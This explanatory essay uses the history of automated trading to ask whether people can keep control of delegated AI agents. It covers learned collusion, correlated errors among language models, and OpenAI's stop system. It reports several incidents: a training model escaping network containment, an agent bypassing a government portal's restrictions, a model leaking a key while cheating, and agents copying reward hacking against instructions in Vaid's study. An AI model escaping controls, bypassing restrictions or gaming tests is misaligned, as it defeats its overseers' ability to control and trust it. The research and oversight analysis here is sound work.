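People earned more if they launched more robots, but less if robots placed a larger share of their orders. Asparouhova and colleagues conclude that the most successful people knew when to use a robot and when to trade by hand, although these people may just have been better traders. Trades that involved a manual order were less likely to be part of a sudden fall in price.

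Two of their findings cast doubt on evidence from real markets. About 40 percent of the robots were takers, far more than studies of exchange records had suggested. A taker that is never offered its price does not appear in those records, so a real market may contain many programs that will act only in a crisis that has not yet happened. The researchers also tried a common statistical test that uses price movements alone to judge whether prices are accurate, and it gave the wrong answer in this experiment, where they knew the correct one.

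### Who keeps the gains

In *Algorithmic Trading, Price Efficiency and Welfare*, Corgnet, DeSantis and Siemroth (2023) tested whether people are better off when a trading program joins the market. They ran 600 100-second markets with 220 participants at Chapman University in California. A share paid either 20 or 80 units of experimental money, and an announcement about halfway through revealed which. Five of the eight traders received an extra 10 units for every share they held at the end, so each share they bought from the other three added 10 units to the total payoff.

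One of the eight traders had three times as many shares as anyone else. In a third of the groups, this trader was a person. In another third, it was a market-making program that quoted prices near the expected value. In the rest, it was a program that posted no offers of its own and accepted any offer it could profit from.

This second program could trade against stale offers, as fast firms do in the speed race that Budish and colleagues described. Within one second of the news, the markets with this program had about 2.5 more trades than the all-human ones, nearly all of them at the expense of people with stale offers.

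| Large trader | Possible gains from trade achieved | Trades at accurate prices | Change in the other seven traders' total payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 35% | 51% | (baseline) |
| Market-making program | 60% | 75% | +2 units, within chance |
| Program that accepts offers | 43% (within chance of 35%) | 65% | −86 units |

The market-making program raised the total payoff by about 52 units per market but kept nearly all of the increase. The other program reduced the seven people's payoff by about 2 percent without reliably adding to the total. It also earned 49 percent more than the market-making program, so an owner who cared only about profit would choose the program that made other people worse off.

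Both programs made prices more accurate and less volatile. A regulator who looked only at those measures would have approved of both and missed the loss to the human traders. Part of the case for the tool reading depends on the inference that savers benefit when market quality is good, and this result weakens that inference.

The losses fell unevenly. Corgnet and colleagues gave participants a short test of careful reasoning. When people traded only with one another, high scorers' median payoff was 15 percent higher than low scorers', but with a program in the market it was only 6 percent higher. Low scorers earned more with a program in the market than without one, probably because accurate prices gave them fewer chances to make costly mistakes. Over the 20 rounds, participants also learned to leave fewer outdated offers for the program to take.

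Each market in the experiment had only one program. Rival market-making programs would have had to undercut one another, and some of the gain might have reached the human traders, as it reached investors when spreads narrowed on the New York Stock Exchange. Corgnet and colleagues also left out the cost of building a fast program, which uses up most of the trading profit in the speed race.

### When programs outpace people

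Johnson and colleagues claimed that markets enter an "all-machine phase" at timescales below about one second, which led the UK government's Foresight project to commission a laboratory test. Cartlidge and Cliff (2012), in *Exploring the “robot phase transition” in experimental human-algorithmic markets*, put six students and six programs in a series of ten-minute markets. They varied how long the programs paused between actions, from a tenth of a second to ten seconds. Each program received the same orders to fill as one of the students, and all trading was anonymous. If speed made no difference, about half of the trades should have been between two people or two programs.

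With the fastest programs, more than half of the trades in every run were between two people or between two programs. With pauses of one second or more, the proportion was statistically indistinguishable from half. People and the fastest programs had begun to trade in separate groups, probably because a fast program accepts a good offer from another program before a person has read it. Cartlidge and Cliff describe this separation as increasing gradually as the programs sped up, without a sudden step, and they call the evidence tentative. Even the slow programs cut their pauses short when a new order or trade arrived, so the actual differences in speed were smaller than the differences in the settings.

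This partial separation did little harm. Prices settled within about 1 percent of the theoretical level at every speed. The programs earned between 0.4 and 1.8 percent more than the students, who still made about 98 percent of the profit available to them. The experiment could not reproduce the brief crashes that Johnson and colleagues counted, because each trader could only buy or only sell, and the researchers controlled the flow of orders.

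Cartlidge and Cliff (2018) say in *Modelling complex financial markets using real-time human-agent trading experiments* that faster programs can also make markets less efficient. They base this on seven runs in 2011, in which students captured 96 percent of their possible profit against slow programs and 91 percent against fast ones. Because of a fault, the programs in those runs accepted the offer on the other side, even at a poor price, whenever the best buying and selling prices were within 15 percent of each other. The researchers cut this threshold to 1 percent for the 2012 runs described above, and the harm from speed disappeared.

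Cartlidge and Cliff suggest that people can steady a market that contains faulty programs, but only if the programs are slow enough. A small trial at a university in Ningbo, China, in 2016 is consistent with this. Its programs could make offers at a loss, and prices settled normally when the programs acted every ten seconds but not when they acted ten times a second. Knight Capital's failure is a real example of a fault that acted too fast for the people watching to stop it in time.

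Another set of runs from March 2012 complicates this explanation. The programs in these 24 runs had the same 15 percent fault, and the students beat them at every speed, earning about 11 percent more. They posted offers far from the normal price and waited for a program to accept. The students were profiting from the fault before the researchers located it in the code. People can evidently cope with a very fast program if it repeats simple mistakes, which gives some support to the tool reading. Knight's competitors also profited from its mistakes.

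### How learning programs come to collude

The programs in these laboratory markets followed rules that people had written. A reinforcement-learning program instead tries different actions, records how much each one earns and gradually favours those that earned most. The economists Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji built a simulated market in which several such programs had more information than the rest of the market about what an asset was worth. The programs could not communicate and had not been told to cooperate, but they learned to trade as a cartel would and made larger profits than they would have made by competing.

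A simple example shows what they had to gain by buying less. Suppose two traders know that a share priced at $100 is really worth $110, and that each unit either of them buys raises the price by $1. If they compete, each does best by buying 3.33 units, given what the other buys. The price rises to $106.67, and each makes about $11.11. If each buys only 2.5 units, the price rises to $105 and each makes $12.50. Both traders make more, but the price ends up further from the share's true value.

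| Each trader's purchase | Resulting price | Profit for each trader |
|---|---|---|
| 3.33 units (competition) | $106.67 | $11.11 |
| 2.5 units (collusion) | $105.00 | $12.50 |
| One buys 3.75, the other 2.5 | $106.25 | $14.06 and $9.38 |

Collusion normally needs an agreement because either trader can make an extra $1.56 by buying more while the other holds back, as the last row shows. *Can Large Language Models Trade?* (Lopez-Lira, 2025) reports that the programs of Dou and colleagues overcame this problem in two ways.

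One was a price trigger, in which each program holds back as long as the price stays at the level joint restraint would produce. If the price rises above that level, the program trades heavily for a while. In the example, a trader who cheats gains $1.56 once and then loses $1.39 in every round of heavy trading that follows, so two rounds are enough to make cheating unprofitable. The programs don't need to exchange messages, because they can detect from the price that somebody has bought too much.

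That works badly when other people's orders move the price at random, since a program then cannot tell cheating from noise. The other route to collusion relies on a flaw in how the programs learn. Heavy trading exposes a program to larger random gains and losses. After an unlucky run, its estimate of what heavy trading earns falls too low, so it stops trading heavily and never collects the results that would correct the estimate. After a lucky run, it keeps trading heavily and the estimate soon corrects itself. Programs therefore stay too cautious for longer than they stay too bold. If all the programs learn in the same way, they all end up cautious and earn more than if they had learned correctly.

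Either way, prices reflect less of what the informed traders know. Dou, Goldstein and Ji found that collusion made prices less informative and trading less competitive. Programs that set prices as market makers can also behave unexpectedly. Lopez-Lira cites work by Colliard, Foucault and Lovo in which such programs charged a larger markup when their losses to better-informed traders fell, the opposite of what theory predicts for competing firms.

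Learned collusion is a difficult case for the tool reading. Each owner sets a legitimate goal, profit, and the program achieves it, so nothing in the accounts would prompt an owner to investigate. An inspector would find no messages between the firms and, where the learning flaw caused the collusion, no punishment strategy. Harm that nobody intended is also difficult to address legally. Even so, the influence that other traders lost has gone to the owners, who can spend the profits as they like.

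It is uncertain how likely such collusion is outside a simulation. Programs of this kind generally need very many rounds against the same opponents, under stable conditions, before their behaviour settles. Real markets keep changing, and profits above the competitive level attract newcomers. In the example, a third informed trader who had not learned to hold back could buy until the price was close to $110. Collusion seems most plausible in markets where a few firms meet constantly and entry is expensive. The London speed races, which six firms dominated, had those features.

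### Language models that do as they are told

A reinforcement-learning program starts with a numerical goal, but people instruct a language model in ordinary words. Lopez-Lira built an artificial stock market to test whether language models can trade on such instructions. Each agent receives a sentence or short paragraph describing the kind of trader it should be, such as a value investor, a follower of price trends, a market maker or an optimist. It then sees the current price, the order book, its own holdings and perhaps dividend information, and replies with an order and its stated reasons. Trading proceeds in rounds because language models are too slow to trade continuously.

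One agent, told only to profit from market inefficiencies, valued a share at $28 by dividing its expected dividend of $1.40 by an interest rate of 5 percent. The market price was $29, so the agent offered to sell 1,000 shares at $29.50.

Lopez-Lira found that the models kept to their assigned strategies. When he varied the share's price from a tenth to three and a half times its value, the value investors tended to buy below that value and sell above it, while the trend followers gave less weight to value and more to recent prices. Depending on the mix of agents, prices could move toward the share's value, form bubbles, or react slowly to news.

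If clients can reliably change a program's behaviour by changing its instructions, that supports the tool reading, and these agents come close to meeting this test. But they followed their instructions even when this lost money, and Lopez-Lira concludes that they aim to carry out instructions accurately, not to maximise profit. A firm could therefore lose heavily if someone gave its agent careless instructions. Lopez-Lira also warns that agents built on the same few models might react alike, and so amplify a shock.

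### Do language models herd?

The economists Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee, of the US Federal Reserve System, tested in 2025 whether language models herd by copying other traders. They used a classic experiment in which traders take turns to buy or sell, after receiving a private clue about an asset's value and seeing what earlier traders did. The models relied more on their own clues than human participants in earlier experiments had, so they herded less. Instructions to maximise profit could still make them herd in situations where copying was the profitable choice.

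That result is reassuring about copying, but it doesn't show whether models herd by reacting alike to the same signal. Hansen and Lee's traders each had a separate clue, whereas many AI agents in a real market might read the same news story and have no private information.

In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) gave seven language models 64 trading scenarios that differed in how far the price was from the share's value, recent price trends, volatility and analysts' opinions. Each model answered every scenario five times, and the researchers averaged its answers. They then divided each trading decision into two parts. If a share is worth $120 and trades at $100, some of a model's buying responds to the $20 gap and helps correct the price. The rest, which they call non-corrective, might respond to the trend or to an analyst's opinion. It acts as an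 error when it pushes the price away from the share's value.

The models' errors tended to point the same way. If they were independent, one model's excess buying would tend to cancel another's excess selling. Errors were more strongly correlated between pairs of models with higher scores on general tests of ability, and whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference. If that is right, a regulator could not solve the problem just by making sure firms bought models from different suppliers.

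The evidence for these two findings is thin. The seven models form 21 pairs, but each model appears in six of them, so the pairs are not independent. Only a few pairs had both models from the same company, too few to rule out an effect. The models were also smaller or older than the strongest available in September 2026, when the paper appeared. If correlation does rise with ability, newer models may agree even more, but the sample is too small to show this reliably.

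### Why a crowd of similar models stays wrong

Correlated errors limit the gain from adding more models, and a short calculation gives the limit. Let N be the number of agents, s² the variance of each agent's error, and r the correlation between any two agents' errors. If the errors average zero over many scenarios, the variance is the average squared error.

To find the variance of the group's average error, add up the variances of all N agents and the covariances of all N(N−1) ordered pairs, then divide by N². Each covariance is r × s², so

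variance of the average = [N × s² + N(N−1) × r × s²] / N²

which simplifies to

variance of the average = (1 − r) × s² / N + r × s²

The first term comes from the independent part of the agents' errors, so it shrinks as more agents join. The second term, which Ross and colleagues call the risk floor, does not depend on the number of agents, N.

In their data, a single model's error had a variance of 0.021 and the floor was 0.010, which makes r about 0.48.

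| Number of agents | Variance of the average error | If the errors were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0210 | 0.0210 |
| 8 | 0.011/8 + 0.010 = 0.0114 | 0.0026 |
| Very large | 0.0100 | Almost 0 |

Using eight models removes a little under half of the variance, and adding a million more would remove hardly any of the rest. An unlimited number of these models would be about as reliable as two independent ones. When Ross and colleagues drew random groups of two to eight models from their data, the results closely followed the formula.

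The same formula also qualifies the claim in the paper's title. The floor is r × s², so better models create more risk only if their errors become more alike (r) faster than they become smaller (s²). Ross and colleagues report that r rises with ability, but they do not show that the floor rises too. Excellent models might agree on nearly everything and still make a market safer than mediocre models would.

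### Accurate signals and shared misinformation

Ross and colleagues next put language models into a simulated market for a single share. The share's true value started at 100, rose to 120 a third of the way through the 100 rounds, and fell to 90 after two thirds. The other participants were a market maker and "noise traders", who bought and sold at random. In each run, all the AI agents used the same model. After every round, the price moved in proportion to the difference between total buying and total selling.

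The agents received a roughly accurate estimate of the share's value. With every model tested, the price followed the true value more closely as agents replaced noise traders. Once it had settled after a jump, the price in markets made up entirely of AI agents differed from the true value by an average of 1.3 to 2.1, depending on the model. Models that placed larger orders in response to a given gap between price and value did better. Acting alike helped here because all the agents were pushing the price in the right direction. But the agents had been given an estimate, so the result does not show that AI agents can work out a value for themselves.

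The researchers then also gave every agent eight pieces of market commentary in every round. In one version the comments were ordinary and pointed in different directions, and the agents still made the price more accurate. In the other, all eight claimed that the estimate of the share's value was 25 to 30 percent too high. An agent that accepted this would value a share worth 120 at about 90, and so would sell at 100 when it should have bought.

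With this shared misinformation, prices became less accurate as more AI agents joined. When AI agents made up the whole market, the average error was five to seven times as large as with noise traders alone. The proportion of orders that moved the price toward the true value fell from 100 percent to 68 percent for a Gemini model and 54 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5. It fell to 42 percent, worse than chance, for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable of the three by general tests. Random traders did less damage because their mistakes cancelled out.

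The test was severe because the commentary was unanimous, lasted the whole simulation, and included instructions to trade on the lower estimate. Lopez-Lira's agents also followed instructions that lost them money, so some of the failure may come from misplaced obedience rather than a mistaken judgment about value. The cause hardly matters for the market, but it affects how easily the problem could be fixed. A firm might be able to fix misplaced obedience by keeping outside text separate from its own instructions, while a shared error of judgment would be harder to remove.

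A market can absorb more similar agents when other traders are willing to buy more. In another simulation, reported in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026), a single false headline crashed the market in every run with 400 agents that made similar decisions.

These results fit the precedent reading's claim that people may understand each program but not the market. A firm that tested its own agent on ordinary commentary would have found that it always traded in the right direction. The danger appears only in a test of many agents together on the same bad information, and no single firm has the access or much reason to run one. Ross and colleagues recommend that authorities check how strongly different models' decisions are correlated, as financial regulators already check whether many banks are exposed to the same loss.

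### Project Logos

Central banks have begun to build such a test. *Project Logos* (2026) is a joint effort by the Bank of England, Germany's Bundesbank and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks. It will put AI agents in charge of investment portfolios in a simulated market and compare them with asset managers that follow fixed rules. The central banks want to know how the agents interpret information and respond to constraints over time, and what makes their decisions more or less alike.

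Studying portfolio managers is useful because people still make many of these decisions. If AI portfolio managers tend to make similar trades at the same time, the project could show this before most firms have handed the job to AI. In June 2026 BIS described the project as ongoing and reported no results.

### What artificial markets leave out

No firm was at risk in these experiments. Corgnet and colleagues paid their participants an average of $28, and the simulated agents had nothing of their own at stake. Owners watch more closely when they are losing real money, so a hedge fund whose agent kept selling shares below their value would probably notice within days and switch it off. The agents in the simulation by Ross and colleagues had no owner who could do so.

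The simulated agents could not spend more cash than they had or sell shares they did not own, but no risk manager set tighter limits or checked unusual orders. Such limits stopped most of Citigroup's mistaken order, so simulations without them probably exaggerate how far one bad signal can push a price. But a firm's own limits can make matters worse for others, as they did in the 2010 flash crash.

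Real markets also contain traders who use different methods and sources of information. Ross and colleagues filled each market with copies of one model and with people trading at random, so no one could recognise a bargain. In a real market, an investor who had visited a company's shops might buy heavily if its share price fell by a quarter for no good reason. The protection this gives depends on how many such investors remain. Weller's evidence that algorithmic trading discourages research suggests there may be fewer than there used to be.

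The simulated market of Ross and colleagues had no exchange staff or regulators to halt trading, correct the false commentary or cancel trades afterwards. Each of these responses has worked at least once in a real market, but each depends on somebody recognising the problem, and plausible commentary that misleads every agent might mislead officials too. Real markets also have dangers that the simulation lacked. For example, falling prices can force investors who have borrowed money to sell, and links between assets can spread a fall from one market to another.

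Long periods of time are the hardest thing to reproduce in a laboratory. The Chapman sessions took just under 90 minutes, and everyone in them could still trade by hand at the end. Gradual disempowerment would happen over years, as firms stopped training people for jobs that programs did and investors forgot how to check a price for themselves. To test this, researchers would have to let people rely on AI agents for a long time, take the agents away without warning, and see whether the market still worked.

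## Which lessons apply to AI delegation outside finance

A lesson from financial markets applies to another field only if the conditions that produced it are also present there. Suppose people kept control of trading programs because an exchange could stop them all at once. That would be a reason for confidence about another field only if someone there could do the same.

### What writers on AI have taken from trading

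The philosopher Nick Bostrom drew three lessons from the 2010 flash crash in *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about AI that might far exceed human abilities. The first was that simple parts can combine into a system that behaves in ways nobody expected. The second was that a program will keep following an instruction after the assumption behind it has failed. For example, the fund company's program treated heavy trading as a sign of plentiful buyers. The third was that automation also helped to end the crash, through the exchange's automatic pause.

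Each of these lessons applies under different conditions. Programs can combine in surprising ways wherever several of them respond to one another, as they soon will in many fields. The lesson about failed assumptions may apply less to a language model, which could notice that its instructions no longer make sense, although Lopez-Lira's trading agents followed their instructions even at a loss. An automatic safeguard needs a measurement that reliably signals trouble. In the futures market that signal was an imminent large price move, and few other fields have a signal as clear.

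Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, treat the crash as an example of a feedback loop, in which a system's output becomes its input. Such loops also occur in arms races and ecological collapses, but in markets they run faster than human overseers can react. Hammond and colleagues expect more of them wherever many fast AI agents interact, even if each agent serves its owner faithfully. They add that some social processes work only because the number of people who take part, and how much each can do, are limited. Jan Kulveit co-wrote both this paper and *Gradual Disempowerment*, so the agreement between the two is not independent support for the latter.

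They also list market rules that might help elsewhere, including enforced pauses and a forced return to an earlier strategy when a system's behaviour crosses a threshold. Such rules can be hard to get right, as their example of the minimum price step shows. They cite research suggesting that a smaller step may reduce programs' incentive to collude, but Lee and Watts found that a larger step led to less algorithmic trading and more accurate prices before earnings reports. A regulator would have to decide whether collusion or less accurate prices mattered more.

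*Selling Spirals* (Frazier, 2024), a Lawfare article, discusses the fear of Gary Gensler, then chair of the SEC, that many institutions would come to rely on the same AI model or data supplier, and that a small fall in prices would then become a crash. Frazier's examples include a 2024 earnings report from the ride-hailing company Lyft, in which a typo put the forecast rise in a measure of profitability at 500 basis points instead of 50. Trading programs bought quickly, and the shares rose by 60 percent before people noticed the mistake.

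According to Frazier, the economist Tyler Cowen responds to Gensler that the number of models will grow and that firms with distinctive ones will do better for their clients. Ross and colleagues found that models from different companies made similar errors, which gives some reason to doubt this, though they tested only seven models.

Frazier credits human intervention with the recovery in 2010, whereas Bostrom stresses the automatic pause. The timing supports Bostrom's account, because the futures price steadied as soon as the five-second pause ended. People made the slower decisions about when to restart their systems and which trades to cancel. A former Goldman Sachs market maker told IT Brew (2025) that the selling programs had no signal to stop, which was true for most individual shares. He had also wondered during the crash whether the trades would stand. That doubt is a drawback of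 making decisions reversible, since traders may hold back when they do not know whether a purchase will count.

### Seven conditions that helped people control markets

Seven features of financial markets made automated trading easier to control:

- Firms that send orders to an exchange need a licence or must go through a broker that has one.
- Trading takes place on a limited number of venues, each with an operator who can halt it.
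- A trading program has a numerical goal, such as profit or the cost of a purchase.
- Losses can show up within seconds.
- A short pause costs little.
- Exchanges can cancel trades.
- Every order has a legal owner.

None of these held perfectly. Knight's staff noticed the problem but didn't understand it, and most of the firm's mistaken trades stood. A recovery also doesn't always show that people were in control. In October 2014, Treasury bond prices returned to normal within minutes although nobody had stepped in.

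The table compares these conditions with those in four other fields. The answers are judgments about typical cases, and particular firms and countries will differ.

| Condition | Company purchasing | Hiring | Software work | Public administration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed participants | Rarely | Rarely | No | Yes, only an authorised agency can decide |
| Few venues | No, contracts are private and scattered | Partly, through large job sites | Partly, through shared code platforms | Yes, often a single agency |
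| Numerical goal | For price, but less so for reliability | Only crude ones | Tests, which may be faulty | Only for part of the job |
| Losses visible within seconds | No, after weeks or years | No, and some never | For crashes, but not for security holes | No, often only after complaints |
| Cheap pauses | For new contracts, but not for daily supplies | Usually | For new code, but not for running services | Not where people depend on payments |
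| Actions that can be cancelled | At a cost | Before the job starts | For code, but not for leaked data | For money, but not for its effects on lives |
| A legal owner for every action | Yes, the buyer | Yes, the employer | Usually | Yes, the agency |

Software work has the most in common with trading, and hiring probably has the least. The only condition that holds almost everywhere is that there is a legal owner, and even that may weaken. Hammond and colleagues note that when an AI agent causes harm that neither its developer nor its user intended or should have expected, both may escape liability. If several agents contributed, a court would also have to divide the responsibility.

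The usefulness of a pause depends partly on whether one operator can stop everyone. When CME halted its futures during the 2010 flash crash, no trader could gain by continuing to trade there. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law applies the comparison with the crash to military AI, where nobody can halt all sides of a conflict at once. It concludes that a person in the loop may then only delay an escalation. Purchasing and hiring are much less dangerous, but they also lack a common operator, so a firm that suspends its own agent leaves its rivals' agents running.

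The slower fields have one advantage over trading. A manager can easily take a day to approve a contract or a job offer, while nobody can approve a quote that lasts a few microseconds. People in these fields therefore have more chance of preventing a mistake, though less chance of seeing one soon after it happens.

### An AI agent that chooses suppliers

Suppose a furniture maker lets an AI agent choose its suppliers. The firm buys 500,000 hinges a year at $1.00 each and puts two in every cabinet. The agent finds a new supplier that charges $0.92 and moves the whole order, which saves $40,000 a year.

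About 18 months after sale, the new hinges begin to fail in 1 percent of cabinets, and each repair costs $40. By then the firm has saved $60,000 and sold 375,000 cabinets with the new hinges. Of these, 3,750 will need repairs, at a total cost of $150,000. The accounts have shown a saving until now, but the firm will lose $90,000 overall.

The furniture maker sets the agent's goal, as a trading firm does, but has more trouble putting it into numbers. An execution algorithm can aim to buy close to the market price at the time the order arrived. Besides offering a good price, a good supplier delivers on time, treats its workers decently and helps out in a shortage. The agent in the example did get what the firm measured. Kulveit and colleagues cite a warning by the AI researcher Paul Christiano that machine learning will make people better at getting what they can measure.

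Finding cheaper parts is less wasteful than the speed race in trading. A trading firm that reacts a microsecond sooner takes a profit that another firm would have made, whereas a cheaper hinge that works saves real resources. If rival furniture makers use similar agents, competition should make them pass much of the saving on to customers. The losers would be suppliers that the agents overlook and purchasing staff who lose their jobs.

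The furniture maker's manager can easily stop the agent by blocking its access to the ordering system, and the factory can use its stock of hinges for a few weeks. Knowing when to stop it is harder. Tyler Capital's head of trading had an alert and a screen to go by, but the furniture maker's manager sees nothing wrong until customers complain.

People could probably explain this failure better than a market crash, because an engineer can take a broken hinge apart and the supplier's staff can answer questions. The agent's own account of its choice would be less reliable, for the reasons Ren and colleagues give about trading agents. The failure would also be harder to explain if many furniture makers' agents had picked the same supplier. Each choice might have been sensible, yet one fire at the supplier's factory could stop production across the industry.

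Reversing the decision could be harder than selling a share. The old supplier may have closed its hinge line after losing the order, and the buyers who knew other suppliers may have left. Kulveit and colleagues describe a related process, anticipatory disinvestment, in which people and firms stop investing in a skill because they expect AI to take it over. For example, a young buyer who expects the agent to improve has little reason to spend five years learning about hinges.

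A limit borrowed from trading would help. Albert Kyle, an economist who studied the 1987 crash for the Brady task force and later co-wrote a study of the 2010 crash, has proposed that exchanges make traders state a maximum speed for each order, so that a large purchase is spread over the day. The furniture maker could similarly let its agent move only a tenth of the hinge order until the new hinges had been in use for 18 months. The expected loss would fall from $90,000 to $9,000, and the old supplier would keep most of its business. But if the new hinges proved sound, the firm would lose $54,000 in savings, and a rival that switched at once would have lower costs in the meantime.

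### Pressure to delegate without a speed race

Outside finance, competition also pushes firms to delegate to AI, but mostly through cost and volume rather than speed. Kulveit and colleagues note that a company can copy an AI system for the price of the computing power and run it day and night, whereas a person needs years of training. Hiring shows how volume alone can create the pressure. If a vacancy draws 200 applications and each takes three minutes to read, a manager needs 10 hours. If applicants use AI to apply for ten times as many jobs, the manager needs 100 hours and will probably let software make the first selection. As in the speed race, both sides spend more and may end up no better off. Hiring is also an example of what Hammond and colleagues describe, a process that worked only because people could write a limited number of application letters.

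The pressure is weaker than in the speed race, where a firm that is slightly slower can win nothing. A furniture maker that pays slightly more for hinges still sells furniture. Firms outside finance should therefore have more freedom to delegate slowly, and a regulator would have more time to act.

OpenAI showed that an AI company can pause despite fierce competition when it stopped training its most capable models for 11 days after an agent reached the internet on 20 September 2026. A joint slowdown has proved harder. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), support from the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic for slowing development helped to trigger an antitrust lawsuit. High-frequency trading firms cannot trust one another to keep such an agreement, and AI companies may also face legal trouble for trying to make one. The case for a public authority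 to set a common rule is therefore stronger in AI than in trading.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

Failures that arise from interaction also seem likely to transfer, and the best recent evidence comes from software. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 AI agents built on six leading commercial models. Each agent had to solve a programming problem in which one of the visible tests was wrong, so every correct solution failed it. Vaid instructed the agents not to use tricks to get past the tests and to report a task they could not complete. An agent cheated if it wrote code that passed the faulty test anyway, for example by returning the wrong answer the test expected.

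In the main model tested, 7 percent of agents cheated when they worked alone. Vaid then gave teams a shared record of their members' earlier submissions, each labelled accepted or rejected by an automatic check. Among agents that saw that a teammate's cheating had been accepted, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work. In networks of 256 agents where submissions had no labels, 44 percent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others.

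Correcting the record reduced copying but did not stop it. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheat lowered copying from 96 to 68 percent. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read each submission and approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat still cheated. The timing of a warning mattered more. When an honest agent posted a warning in the team's chat, the cheating rate was 20 percent if nobody had yet labelled the cheat, and 82 percent if the record already showed it as accepted.

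Vaid thinks agents treat the accepted label as permission and also get a method from the record, which shows them code that passes. In the 2010 flash crash, programs reacted to one another's orders, but their rules stayed the same. Vaid's agents, however, broke a rule they usually kept when alone, so a firm that tested one agent alone would have learned little about how a team would behave.

AI delegation might benefit from handling rejected actions the way markets do. When a broker's system blocks an order, the order never reaches the exchange, so no other firm's program can react to it. In Vaid's study, rejected cheats stayed in the shared record, where every teammate could read them. Vaid suggests testing whether removing them would stop the cheating from spreading, and also recommends accepting work only after it passes hidden tests.

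These findings may not generalise far. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem that an honest agent could not pass. The cheating did not always last, since all 3,055 agents in the networks followed the rule on their next problem. Models also differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test all 84 times it saw an accepted cheat. A purchasing department whose agents share a record might have the same trouble if one agent used a worthless safety certificate to get a supplier past an automatic check, but nobody has tested that.

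### From approving decisions to setting limits

Trading firms stopped approving individual orders long ago and now set limits, monitor totals and keep a switch to halt trading. AI companies have done the same. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes how the company contains its models from training to public release. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news report on the document, explains that models in training take huge numbers of actions without a person checking each one. The company once had 10,000 agents working together on one mathematical problem. It therefore relies on sealed computing environments, automatic monitoring of everything its most advanced models produce in research, and the ability to stop a job.

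An incident on 20 September 2026 tested that arrangement. A model in training found a gap in the network's filters and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* that an alert went off about 12 minutes after the first successful message, and that a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. An automatic stop failed, so the run continued for roughly another two and a half hours until staff shut it down.

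OpenAI now has a central system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop a job. Output also stops if the system goes down, according to OpenAI's *Control Room*. The system acts on the computers that run the models, so it works without researchers having to write a stop function into their programs. Knight Capital had no similar system in 2012.

The 35 seconds start when a person or an automatic monitor decides to stop the job. In the September incident, a stop ordered at the moment of acknowledgement would have taken effect about 15 and a half minutes after the first message, with nearly all of that time spent noticing the problem. A 35-second stop is quick enough for most office work, but at the rate Knight was losing money, it would have lost about $6 million in that time. A halt also doesn't undo earlier actions, such as sending messages or signing contracts.

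OpenAI can do this because it runs the computers its research models work on. Stan reports that experts have doubts about a general switch, because large models run in data centres around the world and a company may not control all of them. US politicians disagree about who should hold such a switch. The AI Kill Switch Act, which two members of the House of Representatives introduced in July 2026, would let the Homeland Security secretary order that a dangerous system be slowed or shut down. A Senate proposal would leave the decision to companies. In stock markets, firms can switch off their own programs, and exchanges can also halt trading for everyone.

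Limits will be harder to set in some fields than in trading. A cap on the value of an order works because a bigger mistaken order usually does more harm, and an AI purchasing agent can have a similar cap. But a hiring program could reject good applicants for a bad reason, one at a time, without exceeding any limit a manager would think to set. Employers would need to compare groups of decisions, for example by having people reassess a random sample of rejected applications.

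### Slow feedback and actions that cannot be undone

Trading firms learn quickly because the market prices every holding all day. Elsewhere, evidence of a mistake may arrive late or never. An employer sees how well its new staff perform, but not how well the people it turned away would have done. If a hiring program wrongly learns that applicants from small colleges do badly, the employer stops interviewing them and never collects the evidence that would correct the program. The trading programs in Dou and colleagues' simulated market stayed too cautious for a similar reason.

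Governments can be slow to act on mistakes even when the victims notice at once. From 2015 an Australian government scheme, later called Robodebt, used automated calculations to claim that welfare recipients had been overpaid. It spread people's yearly earnings evenly over the year, which produced false debts for many who had worked irregularly. Any official could have checked this simple rule, but the government stopped using it only in 2019, after years of complaints and legal challenges. It repaid more than A$700 million. TechSpot reports that, in a more recent Australian failure, an OpenAI agent bypassed restrictions on a Medicare statistics portal in June 2026, and that the authorities heard about it only in September.

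The other advantage of markets, which other fields may lack, is that many mistakes can be reversed. An exchange can restore both parties' money after a bad trade because one share or dollar is as good as another. A refund cannot restore everything lost by a family that sold its car to pay a false debt. In software, only some mistakes are reversible. A programmer can restore yesterday's version of a file in seconds but cannot make a published secret private again. One of OpenAI's internal models published a researcher's access key while trying to cheat on a mathematical task. The company could replace the key but could not undo anything a stranger had already done with it.

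The record of trading programs therefore gives little reason to expect that people in other fields will notice failures in time and correct them. Institutions in those fields can choose to reduce some of the difference. An agency can pay disputed benefits until a person has reviewed the case, and an employer can keep rejected applications and recheck them.

### Are trading programs too narrow to be a precedent?

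One could object that a trading program does one small task and understands nothing else. Kulveit and colleagues themselves make this distinction between AI and earlier automation. A calculator took over arithmetic, but people still had to decide what to calculate. When programs replaced floor traders, people moved into writing, testing and supervising the programs. A general AI system might do those jobs as well, writing the strategy, checking it, monitoring it and drafting the regulator's report. Human control of narrow programs depended on people doing this surrounding work, so it would provide little evidence about control of general ones.

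Many of the pressures seen in trading come from institutions and do not require intelligent machines. Firms raced for speed because of how exchanges processed messages. Citigroup left a temporary limit in place for two years because nobody had the job of reviewing it. UK financial firms rely on outside suppliers for models they do not fully understand. A hospital or a ministry could make any of these mistakes with a far more capable system.

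The reply works for the pressures but not for the outcome. People mostly kept control of narrow programs, but that is weaker evidence about general systems than a loss of control would have been. General systems are harder to predict and can do more, and they may remove some of the conditions that helped people keep control. Vaid's agents can already read about a trick and adopt it, a weakness that programs with fixed rules don't have.

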